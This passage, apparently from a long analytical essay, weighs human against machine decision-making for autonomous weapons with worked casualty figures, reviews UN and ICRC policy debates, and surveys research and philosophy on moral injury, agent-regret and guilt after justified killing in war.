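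A supporter of the machines could accept all this and ask for a limit on their use, such as a cap on the area a machine covers and the number of attacks it makes. Civilians would then benefit from the lower error rate. But many armies want these machines because they are fast and plentiful, so they would have little reason to accept a cap that removed those advantages.

### Requiring both to agree

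An army could have the soldier and the machine judge each person independently, and fire only if both conclude that the person is a lawful target.

Suppose first that the soldier and machine A make independent mistakes, so that a civilian who fools one is no more likely than another civilian to fool the other. The soldier mistakes 5% of civilians for targets and machine A mistakes 2%, so both mistake about 5% of 2%, or one civilian in 1,000. Among 900 civilians, that means about one death. Both correctly identify 80% of 90% of the 100 fighters, so they attack 72.

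Suppose instead that every civilian who fools the machine also fools the soldier. A hunter with a rifle, seen in poor light, might fool both. Requiring the soldier's agreement then protects nobody, and 18 civilians die, the same number as with the machine alone. The last row of the table keeps the number of fighters attacked at 72, to show what happens if only the mistakes about civilians coincide.

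| Who decides | Lawful targets attacked | Missed targets | Mistaken killings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soldier alone** | 80 | 20 | 45 |
| **Machine A alone** | 90 | 10 | 18 |
| **Both must agree, independent mistakes** | 72 | 28 | about 1 |
| **Both must agree, the machine's mistakes all fool the soldier** | 72 | 28 | 18 |

If mistakes are independent, the rule is 97.1% accurate and the machine 97.2%, but an army following the rule kills about 17 fewer civilians. An army that cared only about accuracy would therefore choose the machine.

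Real pairs of deciders will usually fall between the last two rows. Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners, for example, all made the same mistake. A soldier who sees the machine's answer before he looks for himself will be more likely to agree with it, and one with only seconds to decide may agree with everything. To get close to one death, the army would have to let him look before he sees the machine's answer and give him enough time to decide.

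Under the rule, no more civilians can die than if the machine had decided alone about the same people, however much its mistakes overlap with the person's, because a civilian dies only if both make the mistake. This avoids the 27 extra civilian deaths that would result from the person's lower accuracy. A person still judges every target before an attack, which is roughly what Heyns wanted. But the army leaves alone 18 more fighters than it would if machine A decided by itself.

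Missing the fighters may do little harm if they are asleep in barracks or moving away, or if the soldier can wait and look again. The dilemma disappears in these cases, but it returns when the fighters are about to kill people. With independent mistakes, the rule saves about 17 civilians compared with the machine but misses 18 more fighters, so it stops being safer for civilians overall if each of those fighters goes on to kill about one civilian. With fully shared mistakes, it saves no civilians, and a single civilian killed by one of those fighters would make it worse than the machine.

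The rule also fails if the soldier can't answer in time. A ship's crew cannot discuss each of a dozen incoming missiles with a computer, and a drone that has lost its communications link cannot ask anyone. In these cases, requiring agreement means not firing at all. The crew might accept that to avoid hitting an airliner, but probably not if they are alone on the open sea.

As with the human approver, a stricter cut-off on the machine might work as well as the agreement rule. If machine A killed about one civilian when set to attack only 72 fighters, the agreement rule would be no more accurate, and the case for including the soldier would again depend on respect, answerability or mercy.

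### Certifying the weapon beforehand

Heller's alternative is to test the weapon and certify it in advance for a particular use, so that nobody has to approve each attack. Machine A keeps its speed and attacks all 90 fighters, but the 18 civilians still die.

Simpson and Müller note that governments license medicines by type but large structures such as bridges individually. Certifying a weapon is like licensing a drug, while requiring agreement is more like inspecting every bridge. They consider licensing especially important when people can't judge a risk for themselves or haven't agreed to it, as is mostly the case for civilians in a war.

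Machine A's error rate could rise if the enemy or the surroundings changed after the test. If the machine began mistaking more than 5% of civilians for targets, up from 2%, it would be more dangerous to them than the soldier. It would still be certified, and the army might not discover the change until it had counted the civilian deaths.

The agreement rule gives some protection against this. If machine A's error rate rose to 20%, it would kill 180 of the 900 civilians on its own, but about nine if a soldier whose mistakes were independent had to agree. Even if the machine mistook every civilian for a fighter, the soldier's veto would limit the deaths to the 45 civilians he would mistake himself, as long as he kept making his own judgments. Few armies have good reason to trust their tests so completely that they don't need this protection.

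According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a commander must judge before switching on an autonomous weapon whether every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. He must also allow for changes he could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks he can do this only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. It argues that he couldn't do it for a weapon whose workings he can't understand or predict. For complex swarms whose machines learn and together behave in ways nobody designed, testers could offer only probabilities, and the ICRC considers such weapons probably unlawful.

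The objection can't only be that a machine's behaviour is probabilistic, because soldiers' behaviour is too. If there is a difference, it is that a commander can usually guess what sort of mistakes his soldiers will make. Testers might be able to tell him the same about a familiar machine in a familiar place. Certification alone therefore seems best suited to weapons such as a ship's missile defences, which have few kinds of target, few civilians nearby and no time to ask a person. In a town, where there are many civilians and often time to look again, an army would do better to certify the machine and also require a soldier to agree.

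### What the public thinks

Surveys can measure how people react to the idea of machines that kill, but not what 27 lives are worth. In January 2026 Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked about six military uses of AI, three of them lethal, with the machine's role ranging from giving advice to acting without a human.

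People supported non-lethal uses more than lethal ones, and their support fell as the machine became more autonomous. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Respondents who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept fully autonomous killing, but their objection had little connection with their views on the six uses taken together. The best predictor of those views was whether people thought AI was beneficial. Hawkish respondents were also more supportive and, to the researchers' surprise, so were people who saw greater risks in AI, perhaps because they thought their country couldn't do without it.

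These results don't show how strong a reason people think there is for a human to decide. One respondent may oppose autonomous killing regardless of its outcomes, while another may oppose it only because he expects machines to shoot the wrong people. Jungherr and colleagues cite research by Horowitz and Maxey showing that both kinds of opposition exist, but their own survey measured only the principled kind.

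To tell these people apart, a survey experiment would have to vary the machine's error rate across respondents. Someone who thought the reason was absolute would give the same answer at every rate. Someone who thought it only broke ties would choose the machine as soon as it killed fewer civilians than the soldier, and someone in between would switch once the difference in deaths was large enough. The wording would matter too, because people who imagine their own army using the machine may answer differently from people who imagine being the farmer in front of it.

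### What governments have agreed

Governments have not said how many mistaken deaths they would accept to keep a human making the decision. The UN's expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026, according to its chair's hosts at a UN meeting that month. The report sets out elements of a possible agreement but does not say whether the agreement should be binding. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the elements in a July draft of the report. The draft would prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It would require human judgement and control, and testing in realistic and varied conditions. The weapons would also have to identify, select and attack targets predictably and reliably enough.

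A machine like A might meet the testing and reliability requirements. How far it could act alone would depend on how governments interpreted "human judgement and control". The draft did not ban weapons that target people, and governments had dropped an earlier provision that would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

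In October 2026, 163 states at the UN General Assembly voted for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. The United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, while the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaigners wanted the work finished within one year.

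The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons then met in Geneva from 16 November. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. According to Anews, the parties agreed early on 21 November to two more years of work by the experts, who will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

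### A ban limited to weapons that target people

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its working paper proposes outlawing systems that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people.

The legal argument is that a person's status can change within seconds. After a commander activates a weapon, a tank remains a military object, but a fighter may be wounded or surrender before the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier laying down his rifle and raising his hands, who might look to a sensor much like one lifting a rifle to fire. Two civilians stealing weapons from a base might also look identical, though the law protects one who means to sell them for profit but not one who is helping the enemy. If an army released large numbers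 of machines that couldn't recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, they might leave no survivors, and fighting on that basis is a war crime.

The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably judge context, but its examples make this less certain. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, and others treat it only as a request to talk. Soldiers, like machines, can misread it, and no soldier can see why a civilian is stealing a rifle. If a machine proved better at recognising surrender, as Heller expects, this part of the argument would weaken.

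The ICRC has other reasons that don't depend on how well the machine recognises people in battle. Police forces might use the same weapons, even though human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might get hold of them. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, argues similarly in Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'* that states must keep potentially lethal weapons from spreading to unauthorised users, and that the most effective way is to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. Even excellent recognition would not address this concern, and it might make the weapon more attractive to an assassin.

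Such a ban has precedents. Most states have outlawed anti-personnel landmines, and governments banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them widely. Armies also have less to give up now than they may have later, since they mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published in December after the conference, again calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

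Even under the ban, an autonomous weapon could destroy a tank and kill the four people inside without anyone having judged them individually. Someone who accepts Heyns's argument should find this unsatisfactory. Distinguishing between tanks and people makes more sense as a way to prevent mistakes and misuse, because a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter and a weapon that attacks only tanks is of little use to a secret police force.

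Under the ban, an army could still use machine A if a soldier had to agree to each attack, because the machine would then not count as autonomous under the ICRC's definition. The army would therefore not have to choose the unaided soldier and accept the 27 deaths. In the worked example, the ban would then cause the army to miss up to 20 fighters, but it would cause no additional civilian deaths unless those fighters went on to kill civilians.

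## What correct killing does to soldiers and commanders

An army that requires a soldier to agree to each of machine A's attacks may avoid most mistaken killings, but the soldier still helps to kill dozens of fighters, and is right to do so. Most of the evidence on how such killings affect people comes from American troops and veterans and concerns post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and moral injury.

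### Betrayal, transgression and fear

Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, introduced the term *moral injury* in his 1994 book *Achilles in Vietnam*. He meant the harm that follows when someone in authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. For example, if officers know that an ambush killed fishermen but congratulate the patrol anyway, the officers' wrongdoing injures their men. Shay's account hardly applies to the checkpoint soldier who shot the bomber, since nobody betrayed him.

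In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues widened the idea of moral injury to include the effects of a soldier's own acts. *Moral Injury in Veterans of War* (Maguen and Litz, 2012) repeats their definition, under which people risk moral injury when they commit, fail to prevent, witness or learn about acts that "transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". Because the definition depends on the soldier's own beliefs, a soldier who grew up believing that all killing is wrong could suffer moral injury after a killing that the law and his commanders approved.

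PTSD is a diagnosis with a threshold, and it is usually explained mainly by fear. Someone nearly dies, or sees others die, and afterwards has nightmares, avoids reminders and can't stop watching for danger. Maguen and Litz describe moral injury as a matter of degree. Its typical signs are guilt, shame and self-sabotage, such as wrecking a good relationship, but it can also bring the intrusive memories and numbness of PTSD.

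Some evidence suggests that fear and killing harm people differently. Maguen and Litz summarise a 1992 study of 1,709 Vietnam veterans assessed by specialist PTSD teams. Being the target of an attempt to kill was most distinctively linked to the symptoms that define PTSD. Having killed, or having failed to prevent a death, was linked more to general distress and suicide attempts. If that is right, researchers who measure only PTSD will miss part of the harm killing does.

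*Moral Injury, Moral Identity and Warfighting*, an article in *Ethics and Armed Forces*, argues that people can suffer moral injury without doing wrong or being wronged, contrary to what clinicians and philosophers commonly assume. It describes combatants who have killed only justifiably and still have flashbacks and insomnia many years later, and it suggests that they are caught between an ordinary aversion to killing and a job that obliges them to do it. The explanation is plausible, but the article gives no figures on how many such people there are.

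### Killing apart from the rest of combat

Soldiers who kill have usually also come under fire and seen friends die, so their troubles may have nothing to do with the killing. Shira Maguen, a psychologist at the University of California, San Francisco and its affiliated veterans' hospital, has led much of the research on separating the effects of killing from those of other combat experiences.

Maguen, Metzler and colleagues (2009), in *The impact of killing in war on mental health symptoms*, used a government survey of 1,200 men who had served in Vietnam and were interviewed in the 1980s. According to UCSF's *Killing in war associated with PTSD and behavioral and adjustment problems* (2009), 47% said they had killed someone or believed they had. Among 259 men who had also had a clinical interview, killing predicted PTSD symptoms, violent behaviour, difficulty functioning and dissociation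 (a sense of being cut off from one's own thoughts or feelings), even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences and general combat experience. Maguen said she was surprised by how far the effects of being in combat "faded in comparison".

Maguen's next large study, *The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms* (Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues, 2010), also found effects of combat. It analysed the health screenings of 2,797 soldiers back from Iraq. In response to a single yes-or-no question, 40% reported that they had killed others in combat or had reason to believe that others died because of their actions. The researchers controlled for age, sex, education, ethnicity and relationship status, and for whether the soldier had been wounded, seen dead bodies or watched someone die violently.

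Killing still predicted PTSD symptoms, but weakly. Its standardised coefficient, which puts different measures on a common scale, was 0.07, compared with 0.26 for combat exposure. For anger, the coefficients were nearly equal, at 0.10 for killing and 0.12 for combat exposure. Soldiers who had killed had 47% higher odds of relationship problems, while combat exposure had no detectable effect on them. Killing also predicted heavier drinking, but not depression.

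Three yes-or-no questions measure combat only roughly. Two soldiers could give the same answers even if one saw a single day of heavy fighting and the other saw a year of it. The second soldier would be more likely to have killed, so some of the apparent effect of killing may be due to heavier fighting.

A soldier may also have been unwell before he killed anyone. *Association Between Responsibility for the Death of Others and Postdeployment Mental Health* (Khan, Campbell-Sills and colleagues, 2021) could account for this because it used data on 4,645 soldiers from before and after their deployment to Afghanistan in 2012. On their return, 1,057 of them (23%) said they had been directly responsible for a death, nearly always an enemy's.

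Khan and colleagues adjusted for earlier mental disorders and a fuller list of combat experiences. Two to three months after the soldiers came home, those responsible for a death had somewhat more PTSD, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. At eight to nine months, their odds were 42% higher than other soldiers' for PTSD and 55% higher for suicidal thoughts or behaviour, including self-harm. They did not report clearly more depression or more trouble coping with work and home at either point. An army that screened soldiers only in the first weeks after their return could therefore miss much of the harm.

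### Which killings the studies count

The 2010 Iraq study put every killing into one category, so a soldier who shot an armed attacker counted the same as one who shot a child by mistake. For the Vietnam veterans, Maguen and Litz report that killing was more strongly associated with every outcome among men who had killed non-combatants. The overall Vietnam result therefore probably overstates the effect of killing an enemy.

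Khan and colleagues analyzed the killing of enemy combatants separately. Soldiers who had killed at least one had 44% higher odds of PTSD at eight to nine months. If 11 in 100 comparable soldiers who had not killed an enemy had PTSD, which is close to the rate in the whole sample, then about 15 in 100 of those who had killed one would have it and 85 would not. Killing more than one enemy did not seem to raise the odds further, since they were 58% higher after one enemy death and 36% higher after two or more.

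*Combat exposure and behavioral health in U.S. Army Special Forces* (Rivera, LeardMann and colleagues, 2022) grouped 6,262 infantrymen and special forces soldiers by whom they had killed, if anyone, and adjusted for fighting, danger to the soldier and the deaths of others. Compared with soldiers who had killed nobody, those who had killed only enemy combatants had about 1.8 times the odds of a probable mental disorder (PTSD, depression, panic or anxiety). Soldiers who had killed a non-combatant had about twice the odds of those who had killed only enemy combatants.

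Almost all of that last group (94%) had also killed an enemy, so their worse health may partly reflect more killing rather than a worse kind of killing. The soldiers answered only once, so some may have been ill before they killed anyone. Those who had killed only enemies were no more likely to have a drinking problem than those who had killed nobody.

The risk of a suicide attempt also seems to depend on whether a service member was responsible for the death of an enemy or a non-combatant. *Association of Combat Experiences With Suicide Attempts Among Active-Duty US Service Members* reports that responsibility for a non-combatant's death still predicted attempts after adjustment for mental disorders. The link between responsibility for an enemy's death and attempts depended on whether the service member had depression.

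Other researchers have found no harm from killing enemies. Khan and colleagues cite a study of 400 soldiers in which poor mental health was associated with unjust events, such as brutality towards civilians, but not with killing enemy combatants. They point out that the study counted shooting at the enemy as killing, which would make any effect of killing harder to detect. Rivera and colleagues cite one study in which killing an enemy even seemed to protect soldiers from PTSD.

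None of these studies isolates correct lethal decisions. A soldier who shot an enemy trying to surrender would report killing an enemy combatant. The non-combatant category groups together the plumber at the checkpoint, prisoners whom soldiers murdered, and the watchman at the ammunition depot, whose death the commander foresaw and could lawfully accept. Nobody checked the soldiers' answers against what had happened, either. A soldier who mistook a hunter for a fighter and never found out would report killing a fighter, and he might feel just as he would if it were true.

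Khan's and Rivera's figures are the best available for correct killing, but they cover killings of people soldiers believe were enemies. They suggest a moderate increase in risk. To measure correct killing itself, researchers would have to ask what the soldier knew when he fired, whether the rules allowed the shot, and what he learnt afterwards.

Some soldiers condemn themselves for killing an enemy. In *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure*, Chapa cites research by Sheila Frankfurt in which 102 combat veterans named an act that had violated their moral beliefs. For 32 of them, nearly a third, the act was killing an enemy combatant. All 102 had such an act to name, so the share among all veterans who had killed an enemy could be much lower.

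### Watching the man you killed

Chapa, a US Air Force major, also describes a drone strike in early 2015. The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper was following a senior terrorist facilitator in the hills of north-eastern Afghanistan. A boy who seemed to be his son was walking with him. The crew waited until the man was alone, then fired and killed him without harming anyone else. Chapa regards the strike as legal and just, and if the intelligence was sound, the decision to kill was correct.

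The crew then had to stay and assess the damage. The missile had scattered the man's limbs. His son came back and slowly began to put the pieces together in the shape of his father. The pilot had a son about the same age. He said, "I can't watch this," asked another pilot to take the controls, and left the cockpit.

Chapa heard the story second-hand, from a pilot who was in the squadron at the time. We don't know whether the pilot who killed the man had nightmares, thought he had done wrong, or was flying again the next day. It is also hard to tell how much of his distress came from having killed the man, since anyone watching that screen might have wanted to leave the room. But the pilot had caused the boy's grief, and no improvement in the crew's judgement would have prevented it.

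The case shows why drone crews are an interesting test of what killing does to soldiers. They are in no physical danger, so fear for their own lives can't explain their symptoms, and they often see much more of the people they kill than a bomber pilot does.

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of all 709 Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft for the years 2003 to 2011. As Psychiatric News (2013) reported, they looked at 12 mental health outcomes and found no significant difference between the groups in diagnoses of PTSD, depression or anxiety. Both groups had lower rates than the Air Force as a whole, before adjustment for age or other differences. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of killing, because pilots in either group may kill people or go years without firing a weapon.

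It also leaves out the sensor operators, who sit beside the pilots and keep the camera and the targeting laser on the target. Air Force medical records up to 2019 show that drone crew members other than pilots received PTSD diagnoses about a third more often than airmen in other jobs, after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and deployments. Drone pilots had fewer diagnoses than other airmen.

Chappelle and colleagues (2019), in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*, surveyed 715 drone personnel instead of relying on diagnoses. All of them had witnessed at least one traumatic event on screen as it happened. About 44 of them (6.15%) met the symptom criteria for PTSD, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019). Among the soldiers in Khan's survey, 11.8% had PTSD eight to nine months after Afghanistan, though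 the two surveys used different methods.

Those who had seen more events in which bystanders died were more likely to meet the criteria, and so were those who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. This fits the evidence that killing non-combatants harms infantry soldiers more than killing enemies does. Working 51 hours or more a week also raised the odds.

Smaller and weaker sources give mixed evidence on drone operators' mental health. Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016), in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, found that 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes, had average depression and anxiety scores well below the level for a diagnosis. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* claims that drone operators have as much PTSD as some combat troops, or more, and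 cites a rate of 8.2% over two years among US Army operators. That rate is lower than the one among Khan's soldiers, but whether it is high depends on the troops chosen for comparison.

### What a low rate leaves out

A person can suffer greatly after killing someone and still not have a disorder. A PTSD diagnosis requires enough symptoms of the right kinds. A pilot who thinks every evening about the boy he killed, and can no longer play with his own son, may not meet the criteria. His medical records also would not show that he is responsible for a death, or that he judges himself guilty, rightly or wrongly.

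Some people hide what they feel. Pilots, for example, have a strong reason to avoid the doctor, because a psychiatric diagnosis can ground them for months. Armies also choose pilots and special forces partly for their good health, so low rates in these groups are weak evidence of how an ordinary recruit would cope.

Others have never talked about the killing. Angelo (2026), in *Treating Moral Injury*, describes a trial, published in August 2026, of a therapy that Maguen and her colleagues designed for people who have killed in war. The therapy deals directly with the killing and works towards self-forgiveness. The researchers assigned 100 veterans to ten sessions of either this therapy or one that deals with problems in the veteran's present life. Those who received the therapy about killing improved more in symptoms of both PTSD and moral injury. Many of the veterans the researchers spoke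 with had never told anyone about the killing, out of shame or fear of stigma. Some had pushed people away or used drugs for years because they felt they did not deserve to be happy.

These veterans were in treatment, and some were medics who had not killed anyone but blamed themselves for a death they could not prevent. So the trial shows that a burden can stay hidden for a long time, but not how common this is.

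Many soldiers who kill report little distress, and some of them are probably telling the truth. Of the 593 special forces soldiers in Rivera's study, 228 said they had killed someone, and only 39 had a probable mental disorder. Even if all 39 were among the 228, about five in six of those who had killed had no such disorder.

### Did most soldiers refuse to fire?

People who believe that killing goes deeply against human nature often cite S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he claimed that in a typical Second World War battle no more than a quarter of American infantrymen, and usually only 15 to 20%, fired at the enemy. He put this down partly to a fear of killing stronger than the fear of death. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, made the claim famous again in *On Killing* in the 1990s, and writers were still repeating it in 2026.

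Most historians who have examined the figure don't trust it. Marshall said it came from group interviews with infantry companies just after combat. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported finding no sign in Marshall's surviving notes that Marshall had counted who fired, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall to many interviews couldn't remember him asking. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed during the war and found no evidence of a general failure to shoot.

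Some soldiers held their fire, but they may have done so because they couldn't see a target or didn't want to reveal their position. Maguen and colleagues cite a survey in which between 77 and 87% of soldiers in combat infantry units in the Iraq war said they had shot or directed fire at the enemy. Grossman attributes this to armies learning to train away soldiers' reluctance. He may be partly right, but without a reliable figure from the 1940s, nobody can say how reluctant soldiers were to begin with.

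### Those who authorise and do not fire

Hardly any of this research is about commanders, though the samples probably include a few. Khan and colleagues note that a soldier who said he was directly responsible for a death might have meant that he gave the order. Maguen's question about people who died because of the soldier's actions would also cover an officer who called in an air strike. Officers made up about a fifth of Rivera's sample, but the researchers used rank only as a control and didn't report separately on officers who had killed or ordered killing.

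The rest is testimony, and much of it concerns decisions that went wrong or that people still argue about. Ray Ramos authorised fire on a ridge and wrote about it because it hit his own Rangers. He might never have written about it if it had hit the enemy. Generals who win can be startlingly calm about casualties. In the summer of 1864, the Union general William Sherman wrote to his wife that he had begun to regard the death and mangling of a couple of thousand men as a small affair.

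Political leaders leave more records, but these are hard to interpret. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Henry Wallace, a member of Harry Truman's cabinet, wrote in his diary that the president had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing. Truman had told him that wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he disliked killing "all those kids". In later years Truman said he had never lost any sleep over his decision. Both statements may have been sincere, but a president has reasons to look humane in front of a colleague and firm in front of the public, and the diary is Wallace's account of what Truman said. The example also can't show how correct killing affects leaders in general, because people still dispute whether bombing Hiroshima was justified.

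Researchers lack evidence about routine decisions, such as those of an officer who approves several sound strikes a week and never sees the bodies. Distance may spare him the images that led the Reaper pilot to stop flying, but he may be responsible for many more deaths than any of his soldiers. Armies usually record who authorised each strike, so researchers could in principle follow these officers for years, as Khan and colleagues followed the soldiers who went to Afghanistan.

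## Whether guilt fits a justified killing

Clinical studies can show how much a soldier suffers after killing someone, but not whether he has anything to feel guilty about. Guilt includes a belief that one has done wrong, and that belief can be true or false. The philosopher Nancy Sherman treats emotions in general this way in *Moral Injury* (2025), an issue of the journal Ethics and Armed Forces. She takes from Aristotle the idea that anger contains a judgement that someone has wronged you. Anger can therefore be fitting or misplaced, and too strong or too long-lasting, and the same seems true of guilt.

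Suppose a sentry is guarding a bridge while his unit sleeps behind him. A man runs at the post firing a rifle, and the sentry, who has no other way to stop him, shoots him dead. The next day an interpreter who knew the man tells the sentry that he was a 23-year-old baker with a small daughter, and that he had joined the local militia a month earlier, after a shell killed his brother.

The sentry may have nothing to feel guilty about. He may have reason to feel a special kind of regret that falls short of guilt. Or he may have wronged the baker, even though he was right to shoot. A rough test is whether he owes the baker's family an apology.

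### No wrong, so no guilt

On the simplest view, the sentry owes them none. The baker was trying to kill people, and the sentry used no more force than he needed to stop him. If the sentry believes he is guilty, he is mistaken, and his friends should help him see that.

People who take this view often object to the common saying that killing is always wrong but necessary in war. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made a similar claim, that justice may sometimes oblige a Christian to kill but the killing remains morally evil. Some Christian defenders of just war reply that whether killing is right or wrong, like cutting, depends on the circumstances. A surgeon who amputates a leg and a sadist who cuts one off do much the same damage, but only the sadist does wrong. The surgeon's patient has still lost a leg, and the baker's death can likewise be terrible even if the sentry did nothing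 wrong.

One objection is that the patient agreed to the operation and benefits from it, while the baker didn't agree to be shot. The usual answer is that the baker lost his right not to be killed when he attacked. Some writers call this a kind of consent, which stretches the meaning of the word, but the argument depends only on the loss of the right.

Others in this tradition say that the sentry intended to stop the attack, not to kill the man. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought it absurd to claim that we don't intend the means we choose, and a sentry who aims at a man's chest would have trouble answering her. But if the baker had lost his right, the sentry needn't deny that he meant to kill him.

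These writers also claim that the saying harms soldiers, because a recruit who believes it risks moral injury just by doing his duty. They think the saying helps explain the psychiatric casualties of Iraq and Afghanistan. This is plausible, but testing it would require asking recruits what they believe about killing before they fight, then following them for years. Asking only veterans could mislead, because a man who feels terrible about a killing may conclude from the feeling that killing is always wrong.

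The philosopher Philipp Gisbertz-Astolfi, in the same issue of Ethics and Armed Forces, considers soldiers who have legitimately killed child soldiers and find what they did abhorrent. He thinks they should recognise that the killing was legitimate, and that they have nothing to forgive themselves for. The issue's editorial describes the real case of a US Marine called Nik, who shot a 12-year-old Afghan boy firing at him and his comrades. Nobody could fault him, but he was convinced that he had done something deeply reprehensible. The journalist who heard the story didn't know what to say. Then another Marine said, in stronger words, that it was messed up, and everyone nodded.

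That reply doesn't contradict Gisbertz-Astolfi, since a boy's death can be awful without being Nik's fault. But it suggests that telling Nik again that he was allowed to shoot would not have helped much.

The view is still useful to the sentry. Chapa criticises the habit of calling enemies "bad guys" who deserve to die, because it treats killing in war as punishment. He thinks the justification depends on who should bear a harm that somebody must suffer. Someone was going to die at the bridge, and it was fairer for the attacker to die than the men he was attacking. A sentry who told himself that the attacker was evil will lose his justification when he hears about the daughter and the brother, but nothing the interpreter tells him will undermine it if he understood that he was protecting the men behind him.

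But he may still mind, in a way the interpreter doesn't, that he was the one who killed the baker.

### The lorry driver

The English philosopher Bernard Williams named this kind of feeling *agent-regret* in his 1976 paper "Moral Luck". It is the regret that belongs to the person who caused a harm, whether or not he was at fault. In Williams's example, a lorry driver who is driving carefully runs over a child who has darted into the road. Everyone who saw it is horrified, but the driver feels something the others don't, because he killed the child. Other people will rightly tell him that he couldn't have helped it, but they would think it odd if he agreed at once and drove on.

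*Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) describes agent-regret as distress at the bad results of acts for which we are causally but not morally responsible. Williams expects the driver who killed a child to feel something close to self-reproach, but it is unclear what he would be reproaching himself for. Perhaps he is judging what he did by his values as well as his duties. He broke no duty, but he cares about children's lives and has ended one. Or perhaps he is answerable without being to blame. The child's parents might reasonably expect him to come and face them, though they wouldn't expect it of a passer-by.

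Both explanations seem to fit the sentry. He values human life and has taken one, and he might want to write to the baker's family or send them money, even if he owes them no apology. If all he thinks is "I killed him", he isn't mistaken.

The comparison works less well in other respects. The driver desperately wishes he had taken another road, and nobody would have been worse off if he had. The sentry can't wish he had held his fire without also wishing his friends had been left exposed to the baker's fire. He can wish the baker had stayed at home, but so can the interpreter. He can wish another man had been on guard, but then that man would have had to kill the baker.

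The sentry also aimed at the baker, whereas the driver didn't aim at anyone, and the child he killed had threatened nobody. On Sussman's description, the driver isn't morally responsible for the child's death, but the sentry is responsible for the baker's, even though he can give a good answer for it.

Williams meant agent-regret to cover intended acts as well as accidents, and the driver is an extreme case. So the sentry may feel agent-regret, but the driver's case is less useful for understanding him than for understanding the soldier at the checkpoint who shot the plumber after a credible warning. That soldier meant to shoot, but he would undo it if he could, and since the van was full of tools, nobody would have been worse off if he hadn't fired.

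The case of a soldier Sherman knew is even more like the driver's. He was in command when a turret gun misfired and killed one of his own privates. Sherman lists guilt over such accidents alongside guilt over carrying out orders one knew to be unjust. If emotions contain judgements, as she says, these cases need different treatment, because the commander is mistaken if he thinks he did wrong, while a soldier who knowingly followed an unjust order is not. She also writes that we would think a soldier hardened if war's suffering left him numb. That is a good reason to expect the sentry to feel something, but it doesn't show that he should feel guilty.

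Chapa thinks that even a justified killing leaves a *moral remainder*, the badness of the killing that remains after good reasons have outweighed it. He tells soldiers to expect it and not to mistake it for a personal failing. The sentry has reason for sorrow or agent-regret if the remainder is a loss, like the patient's leg, but he has reason for guilt if it is a wrong done to the person who died.

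### Dirty hands

Walzer (1973) argues in *Political Action* that someone can do the right thing and still be guilty of a wrong. He imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war he has always opposed. When the politician arrives in the colonial capital to negotiate, rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to explode within 24 hours. His officials ask permission to torture a captured rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. The politician believes that torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. He now has *dirty hands*, meaning that as a leader he has done what is right overall but still wronged someone by doing it.

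This sounds like a contradiction, but Walzer replies that a moral rule still applies when there is a good enough reason to break it. The prisoner had a claim not to be tortured, whatever else he deserved, and saving the people in the buildings doesn't cancel that claim. So the politician is guilty and should believe that he is. Walzer rejects the suggestion that guilt is only a useful feeling that keeps leaders from breaking rules too easily, because a leader who believed this would have no reason to go on feeling guilty. Tillyris, in *Dirty Hands and Suffering*, quotes a similar view from the philosopher Stephen de Wijze, who takes guilt after such choices as evidence that moral demands really conflict, rather than as a primitive leftover.

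Walzer wants the politician to feel guilty partly because his willingness to admit and bear his guilt is the only evidence he can offer others that he is prepared to do what his office requires and is still a good man. A leader who ordered the same torture and felt nothing would be more frightening.

But people also feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong, as Walzer recognises. He discusses the practice of giving some members of a firing squad blank cartridges so that nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. If the execution is just, the men are innocent but will probably feel guilty anyway, and Walzer is glad if the blanks spare them that guilt. He then imagines a man who believes the prisoner is innocent but agrees to take part for some overriding reason. If the blanks comfort this man, Walzer says, he can't have held his belief very seriously.

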